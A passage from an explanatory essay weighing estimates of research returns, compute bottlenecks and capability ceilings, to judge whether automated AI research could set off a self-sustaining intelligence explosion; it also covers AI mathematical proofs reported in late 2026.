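Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training software became about three times as efficient each year. In 2024 OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. After some adjustments, Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of about two-thirds and labour a weight of one-third. Expressed as continuous growth rates, the figures give

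*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This is just below the threshold, but the true value could be higher because OpenAI also drew on academic research, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly.

The estimates of *r* fall much further if an automated lab has a fixed number of chips, because only its labour can grow. If labour has a weight of one-third, doubling the researchers raises total research effort by only 26%, and every estimate of *r* shrinks by a factor of three. The central values fall to about 0.6 for language models and 0.4 for computer vision, and even the top of the range for language models barely passes 1. Under these assumptions, the evidence that looked favourable to an explosion becomes unfavourable.

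### Gains from chips that look like gains from ideas

Labs improved their software and enlarged their training runs at the same time. If a new method helps mainly in large runs, some of the progress attributed to research is due to additional chips.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new designs. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), they found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM in a run of about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations. When the same software was given 30 times as much compute, the Transformer was 26 times as efficient.

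Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the largest runs and estimated that the innovations they studied made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli points out that changes whose benefit depends on scale account for a factor of 2,700. That leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else, or only 9% a year. Most of the overall gain came from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

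An automated lab with fixed chips might then have little to gain from research. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with two formulas. Researchers usually assume that capability *C* is the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *T*:

*C* = *A* × *T*.

If better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them, the formula might instead be

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

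where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Suppose *T* is 100. Raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 changes nothing. However good the researchers are, they need more chips to make progress.

But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. A lab with a fixed number of chips would have good reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as academic labs already do. Cunningham and colleagues mention one encouraging case, in which better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year for a model of fixed ability, far more than 9%.

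The work of Gundlach and colleagues has limits. Their largest experiments used about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so they extrapolated by a factor of 100,000 to reach the scale of leading models. They also left out post-training. Scale alone can't explain why AI systems improved a lot in the year before Epoch AI published its essay, since training compute grew little in that time.

Anson Ho, who wrote the essay, also worked on the estimates of *r*. He now thinks training software improves about tenfold a year instead of threefold, though his 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold. With the same research effort, the faster rate would roughly double *r*. But he also thinks earlier work credited researchers with gains that came from scaling. On balance, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before, but he doesn't rule it out.

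### Better data and the supply of it

A tenfold improvement every year is hard to explain by better algorithms. It would compound to about a millionfold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the two have broadly similar designs. Ho thinks much of the improvement came from better training data. Labs used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter them heavily and add examples written by experts or by other models.

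Data from a stronger model can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, learned from a larger model, BERT, and kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT in the first place. Copying a stronger model also doesn't show how to build an even stronger one.

According to Chan and colleagues, the internet is growing too slowly to supply the human data needed to support even the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, models can get around this by producing their own attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. AI research is partly suited to this approach, since an agent can test whether a change makes training faster. But in biology, each answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

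The importance of data therefore hurts the case for a runaway if better data has to come from human experts and the physical world, because software research can't replace those sources. It helps the case if AI can write the exercises and check the answers, since producing data then becomes part of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering to give only a one-time boost, but think AI might be able to supply more of the exercises used in post-training.

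### Whether researchers can stand in for chips

A large automated workforce might design its experiments so carefully that it needs fewer of them, or it might spend most of its time waiting for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which is more likely from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between people and compute between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year.

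Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, between compute and research staff. It is the percentage by which a lab raises its ratio of compute to staff when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. When *σ* is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so enough AI researchers can make up for a fixed number of chips, and whether progress accelerates depends on *r*. When *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed number of chips caps research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that a fixed human staff could have started one, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

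Their first specification uses total research compute. With *K* for that compute, *H* for staff, *w* for wages and *p* for the price of compute, it is

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*p*) + constant.

This gives *σ* = 2.58, so compute and researchers look like good substitutes.

The second specification counts experiments at roughly the scale of the lab's leading models, so the same compute allows fewer experiments as those models grow. This gives *σ* = −0.10. In the model, *σ* cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

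The same facts can support opposite answers about whether labs can replace researchers with compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while leading models come to need a hundred times as much of it. A lab that spends a growing share of its budget on compute then seems to be replacing expensive people with a cheaper input. But a full-size experiment now costs ten times as much as before, so if the lab needs such experiments, it is spending more on something that has become more expensive, presumably because it can't do without it.

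Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two specifications. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of leading models shouldn't have changed the answer. The second has a serious weakness because they had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that every lab always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant. The later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments suggests a very different ratio. An error that stayed the same every year would not affect the result, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the result could be badly wrong.

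The disagreement is over how much a lab can learn from small experiments. If researchers can predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousand times smaller, they can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-size run. A fixed factor of a thousand doesn't change the argument, because full-size runs keep growing. But if AI researchers became steadily better at such predictions, they could in effect run more experiments without more chips. Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, although small tests may be a poor guide to what works at much larger scales.

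Better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a lab tests its ideas on models of a fixed ability, doubling efficiency lets it run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then grow together, so an *r* above 1 is enough even if they are complements. This doesn't work if each experiment has to use as much compute as the latest full-size run, because the same chips then allow the same number of experiments.

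Complements can still allow a large speed-up before the ceiling. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post with almost the same title, Davidson considers an assumption that corresponds to *σ* of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. If compute and labour have equal weights, the general rule is that unlimited labour multiplies research effort by at most

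2<sup>*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup>.

The ceiling is about 30 for *σ* = 0.83 and only 2 for *σ* = 0.5, while for *σ* = 0 extra labour has no effect. A ceiling of 30 would prevent infinite growth but would matter little to people living through the speed-up.

A reader of Davidson's post argued that research labour and compute are unlikely to be strong complements, because the ratio between them has varied by orders of magnitude. If each depended heavily on the other, the scarcer one should have become a hard bottleneck by now, and it hasn't. Davidson found this persuasive for total compute but less so for experiments close to full size.

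If chips do matter this much, progress depends on how many more the labs can get. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Cunningham and colleagues think that shortages of power or capital could slow this growth. Local opposition is already a problem. Drawing on a report in *The Economist*, they count at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Slower growth in compute would slow ordinary progress, but it could end an acceleration altogether if extra researchers can't make up for the missing chips.

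### The strength of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid choosing an exact formula for research. They ask how strongly each step of the loop responds to the one before, and express the answers as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of three of them:

- The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency rises, in the long run, when total research effort rises by 1%. Total effort includes people, experiments and AI agents.
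- The response of research to capability is how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
- The response of capability to efficiency is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient and training compute stays the same.

Progress keeps accelerating without outside help if the product is above 1.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on a single scale. Across past models, doubling training compute added about 4.5 points to the index, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on the scale they use. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

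The hardest number to find is the response of research to capability, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each additional index point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Suppose a lab gets a model that scores one point higher and raises productivity by that much. With a return of 1, algorithms become about 15% more efficient, which adds about one further point (0.15 × 6.5), as much as the initial gain. If the productivity gain were larger, each trip around the loop would add more than the last.

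For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. Anthropic's research staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is about 9% per point, since 1.09<sup>16</sup> is approximately 4. The strength of the loop is then

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6.

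At that strength, one point gained from outside the loop leads to another 0.6 points, then 0.36, and so on, adding about 1.5 points in total. The loop makes AI progress considerably faster but can't by itself keep it accelerating.

The 9% figure is very rough. It relies on a fourfold gain reported by staff who were using a different model, Mythos Preview. If the true gain was only twofold, the figure is about 4% per point and the strength about 0.3. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became useful very quickly. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and again over the last four, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the response is probably rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

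The return to research is just as important and nearly as uncertain. The following table keeps their other two numbers and changes only this one:

| Evidence for the return to research | Return | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Only gains that do not depend on scale, at 9% a year | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Software and research inputs both triple each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume | 1.0 | 0.6 |
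| Computer vision papers, from Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.7 |
| Language model papers, from Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.1 |
| Software improves tenfold a year and inputs triple | 2.1 | 1.2 |

So the conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends on a return of about 1. With the central estimate for language models, the loop would already be slightly above the threshold. Given the problems with that estimate described above, this doesn't show that an explosion has begun, but the calculation can't confidently rule one out.

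Research inputs may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If software did not improve correspondingly faster, each unit of research input now yields less improvement.

An experiment at METR suggests that AI agents doing AI research can quickly run into diminishing returns. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. When people did the work, each 1% of speed-up cost roughly $2,500, but their returns fell much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take all the fruit within reach. A more capable agent can find improvements that these agents could not, so the experiment casts more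 doubt on gains from running ever more copies of the same agent than on a loop in which each generation is more capable.

### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

Tadepalli's model treats these two kinds of progress separately and requires both returns to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return at 1.07, barely above the threshold, and the capability return at 3.45.

The efficiency return depends on how much more work AI can do each year with the same compute. The main evidence is the price of running openly available models. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the cost of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli gives this estimate half the weight and divides the rest among three estimates from training, including the 9% a year that does not depend on scale. The combined rate is about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at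 the leading labs grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two continuous growth rates is

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

The efficiency return depends heavily on the choice of evidence. It would be about 1.3 without the 9% estimate and about 0.1 using only that estimate.

To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do all research tasks up to a certain length. METR's time horizons show how quickly this length is growing, and the times people needed for METR's test tasks roughly indicate how research work is split between short and long tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software. The return is far above 1 partly because the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research, so automating more of them raises that limit considerably.

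This estimate also rests on little data. Only 15 of METR's tasks with measured human times took longer than four hours, and the calculation depends on how common such long tasks are in real research. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they may not resemble the work that is hardest to automate.

To account for such uncertainty, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. The efficiency return was above 1 in 56% of the simulations, the capability return in 85%, and both in 49%. The last figure depends on which values Tadepalli considered plausible, so it is not the probability of an explosion. A more useful result is that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced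 an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

### Measurements that could decide the matter

The labs already have some of the missing numbers. Public estimates of training compute are unreliable for models released since 2024, so outsiders can't calculate recent efficiency gains accurately. There are no public figures for how much the labs spend on running AI for research, as opposed to paying people or running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask the labs to publish their training compute and this spending. The spending figures would help show whether research inputs are growing faster than software improves.

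Records can't show what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold while chips did not, because this has never happened. Ho and Whitfill therefore recommend experiments. A lab could give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. It could also test whether methods developed in small runs still work in large ones, and retrain models with old and new data to measure how much progress comes from data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply, by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

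A reader of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* doubted that its proposed experiments were feasible and suggested instead studying the obstacles to automating real research, such as how much data models need to learn something new. That would help show whether machines can do every step of research, but even machines that could might make fewer and fewer discoveries.

The most direct test would extend the one Trammell proposed, in which larger and larger groups of agents work on the same problem. A lab could give most of the groups the same number of chips for experiments, and a few of the smaller groups ten times as many. If the extra agents helped almost as much as the extra chips, compute would be less of a bottleneck than many people fear. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether more capable agents get more out of the same experiments. But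 the results would have to hold up in full-size training runs, and only a few companies have enough chips to check that.

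## Whether the loop would end in superintelligence

A loop that keeps accelerating might increase something other than intelligence. Most models of runaway growth track efficiency, and AI's most impressive results so far come from fields where a machine can check the answer. The old argument's fifth premise is stronger, because it requires general intelligence to grow without hitting a low ceiling.

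### More researchers of the same quality

Suppose an AI can do any research task that takes a skilled person up to a day, and nothing longer. If its software becomes a thousand times as efficient, a lab can run a thousand times as many copies on the same chips, but every copy will still fail at a week-long task unless the task can be split into pieces of a day or less.

Tadepalli counts an improvement as a gain in capability only if it raises this threshold. Doing the tasks below it with fewer resources is a gain in efficiency. So is doing them better, because in the model, one outstanding result is worth some number of adequate ones.

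Cunningham and colleagues suggest a rough way to convert between the number of AI researchers and their quality. They write the labour that AI supplies as *KC*<sup>*γ*</sup>, where *K* is the compute for running AI researchers and *C* is their capability. Older estimates put *γ* between 0.15 and 0.3 if the Epoch Capabilities Index is the logarithm of *C*. One more index point then adds as much labour as running 16% to 35% more copies. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would supply as much labour as 11 to 120 copies of the older model. That is believable for routine coding, where a lab can run many attempts and keep the one that passes the tests, but hard to believe for a problem that no copy of the older model could solve.

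Ord replies in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that cheap, fast researchers can also look for ways to make AI more intelligent. This is a good reply because researchers don't have to be as capable as what they build. People have already built machines that prove theorems no person could prove.

But it assumes that more research will find a way to raise quality in every field that matters, and Ord admits that efficiency models don't cover this part of the explosion. He doubts that even unlimited compute would be enough with current designs and training methods. Much recent progress came from training on problems with checkable answers, and performance may level off where nobody has a clear way to score the output.

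### Skills outside the loop

The loop needs machines that are good at improving algorithms, but they don't have to be good at much else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of capability. Narrow capability is skill at improving algorithms, and it feeds back into algorithmic efficiency, *A*. Broad capability, which produces economic output, rises when algorithms improve but does not feed back into the loop.

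Let *p* again be the percentage by which the speed of improvement in *A* rises when *A* rises by 1%. Algorithms accelerate if *p* is above 1, whatever happens to broad capability. For broad capability to accelerate too, enough of each gain has to get through to it. If *s* is the percentage by which this pass-through changes when *A* rises by 1%, the condition is

*p* + *s* > 1.

If *p* = 1.3 and *s* = −0.5, then by the time *A* has risen a hundredfold, algorithms are improving at four times their original percentage rate, but broad capability is growing at only 40% of its original rate. Someone watching the rest of the economy would therefore see AI progress slowing down even during an explosion in algorithmic progress.

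Cunningham and colleagues think *s* could be negative because broad skills may depend on scarce data. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so ordinary scaling might make them better than people at improving algorithms but still worse at practical work. But scores on the Epoch index have risen by about the same amount with each doubling of training compute, over many orders of magnitude. This suggests that *s* is close to zero, at least for the skills that benchmarks measure. Benchmarks favour work that is easy to score, though, so the index could miss the skills that are falling behind.

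The clean split is a simplification, as Cunningham and colleagues say. A narrow acceleration would probably also reach mathematics, software and games, where results are easy to check. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and imagine old mathematical puzzles being solved and breakthroughs in computational chemistry while messier fields progress slowly. That world would be strange and possibly dangerous, but it would not yet have a machine far better than the best humans in nearly every domain.

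### Growth spurts

The loop can also stall within AI research, because AI will be better at improving some parts of model-building than others. Suppose making a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI halves the compute that process needs every year, the total falls from 100 units to 75, 62.5, 56.3 and 53.1. Overall efficiency rises by 33% in the first year, then by 20%, 11% and 6%, and never reaches double its starting level.

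Cunningham and colleagues write this case as

1/*A* = 1/*A*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*A*<sub>2</sub>,

where *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> are the efficiencies of the two processes, so the fractions are their costs. However large *A*<sub>2</sub> becomes, *A* stays below *A*<sub>1</sub>. Speeding up the halvings brings the limit closer in time without raising it. They call the result a growth spurt. It lasts until the neglected process accounts for nearly all of the cost, and another can begin if AI then learns to improve that process as well.

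A spurt of improvement can still be large. By Amdahl's law, overall efficiency can rise almost a hundredfold if the process that isn't improving starts out using only 1% of the resources. A spurt can also end because the process that is improving has little room left to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as efficient.

The biggest gains should come where testing takes few resources, such as in lowering the cost of running a finished model. Better network designs are harder to verify. Early measurements of the loop are therefore difficult to interpret. The roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic could be the start of a lasting acceleration or a temporary gain from solving the easier problems.

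### Measures that can reach infinity

A curve can rise to infinity without describing anything extraordinary. A program that gets 90% of its tasks right fails about once in 10 tasks. At 99% it fails once in 100, at 99.9% once in 1,000, and at 100% never. The average time between failures becomes infinite, even though the percentage of correct answers has only risen from 90% to 100%. Ord compares this to an infinity in an early mathematical description of the edge of a black hole, which physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

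METR's time horizon is a similar kind of measure. Tadepalli cites Ord's model, in which an AI has the same chance of failing in every hour's worth of a task. If that chance is 7%, the AI's horizon, the task length it has even odds of finishing, is about 10 hours. At 0.7% the horizon is about 100 hours, and at zero it is infinite. An AI with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of tasks in METR's collection perfectly, at any length. It might still lack creativity, learn slowly from new examples or be unable to learn on the job, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute.

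An infinite horizon need not make the loop faster, either, since an AI that never fails can still take months over a training run.

Time horizons are still useful, since an AI that reliably finishes month-long projects would greatly change a laboratory. But a horizon that curves sharply upward is evidence of growing reliability on one family of tasks, though people often read it as evidence that superintelligence is approaching.

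### How low the ceiling could be

Physics sets the highest limits on intelligence. Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game from a bad enough starting position, and could not predict some chaotic systems. The solar system also has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, so a mind that needed the energy of many stars would take a very long time to build. These limits are compatible with the fifth premise because they are far above human intelligence.

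The limits of present technology could stop the loop much sooner. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use compute far less effectively than some other design would. Engineers could escape either limit by switching to a different technology, but AI that is excellent at refining neural networks won't necessarily find what should replace them.

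Training data may set the lowest limit on how far the loop can go. Much human skill is never put into words, and much of what a professional knows is about particular people and places. A machine could therefore be brilliant at everything in its data and mediocre at the rest. People learn such skills from the experience of a single lifetime, so this is a limit of current learning methods rather than of intelligence. The loop could also end early because of a weakness in the AI that started it, so two intelligence explosions with different starting points might end at different levels.

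It would be hard to see a ceiling coming. In the standard equation for growth towards a limit *L*, ability *A* grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*L*).

If the limit is a thousand times the starting level, the percentage growth rate slows by only 1% after a tenfold improvement and by 10% after a hundredfold one. With noisy measurements, a lab that had improved its AI tenfold could hardly tell this limit from one a thousand times higher. Years of smooth progress are therefore weak evidence against a low limit.

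### What machines proved in the autumn of 2026

In fields where results can be checked, any ceiling on AI ability is clearly above the human level. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely an efficient program can approximate the best answer to certain problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

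The results in November were even more famous. Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

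OpenAI then settled how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers must grow with their width. The exponent is exactly 9/4, so doubling the width multiplies the work by about 4.8. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes that he had never expected that it would be much easier to prove the exponent is above 2 than to resolve P versus NP.

These proofs show that machines can do more than repeat what people already know, because mathematicians had looked for some of them for decades without success. But Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the Unique Games proof read "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics", that much of it was unclear, and that it mentioned earlier work for no stated reason. A proof checker accepts a correct proof however badly it reads. When Aaronson wrote about the October results, almost nobody had understood any of the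 proofs.

### Whether the skill has carried over

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, included tasks that depend on judgement. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR tested public models, and the companies may have used stronger ones for their proofs. Even so, the contrast with the proofs is large, and an automated AI lab would constantly have to design good tests.

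The writer Benjamin Todd argues that people confuse being worse at something with failing to improve at it. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and gives several examples:

- **Conceptual reasoning.** On a set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, models' scores have been moving steadily closer to those of human experts. If the trend since 2023 continues, the models will match the experts in the first half of 2028.
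- **Research taste.** One benchmark asks models to design experiments and measures how much compute they need to reach a given result. Progress on it sped up around the start of 2026.
- **Legal work.** On realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.
- **Writing.** In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to passages by famous authors more than half the time.

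These examples refute the claim that AI improves only at mathematics and coding, but some of them are easier to check than they sound. The research taste benchmark gives the model a goal and measures how much compute it uses, so it doesn't test whether the model can choose a worthwhile goal. Agreeing with experts about an argument is also easier than thinking of a new one. A model that can write a short passage readers like may still be unable to write a coherent novel.

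They also don't show that skill has carried over from one field to another. Legal scores could have risen because mathematical training improves reasoning in general, or because companies trained their models on legal work. Only the first would make it easier for a loop that is good at improving algorithms to produce general intelligence with little outside help, because the second would require experts and new data for each field. A lab could distinguish the two by training one copy of a model further on mathematics and code alone, then having experts compare its legal arguments and research plans with the original's, without knowing which model wrote which.

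The indirect evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted. A fourth measure, in which models work without outside tools, showed no comparable speed-up. Recent training had not focused on that setting, so this is what one would expect if skill carries over poorly to areas companies haven't focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the speed-up, too little to be sure of detecting a change.

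*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses records from inside the labs to estimate the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real research. It compares the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. The lengths estimated from benchmarks are 33 times those of real research tasks at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Each ratio is a little more than five doublings, so if task length doubles every four months, AI on real research would be about 20 months behind AI on benchmarks. This is close to Todd's figure of a couple of years.

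Naam and Todd disagree about how the gap will change. Todd expects the harder tasks to follow the same path with a delay, and thinks four more years of current trends would make AI superhuman at many of them. Naam finds that the gap is growing, because task lengths at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. But four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold down the success rate. If the gap keeps widening for another year or two, Todd's forecast will be hard to defend.

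A better learning algorithm could make the trends irrelevant. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep updating its weights while it works, and that this could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Todd thinks finding such an algorithm is probably a task whose results can be checked, and that it could take as little as a year.

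The idea is plausible because scarce expert judgement makes open-ended skills expensive to train. If a model needs experts to grade 100,000 legal arguments at $100 each, the grading costs $10 million. If it needs only 1,000, the cost falls to $100,000, and a company could afford to do the same in hundreds of fields. A lab can check whether an algorithm learns a known skill from fewer examples, but people would still have to decide whether it also learns good judgement, at least until they trusted a machine to decide.
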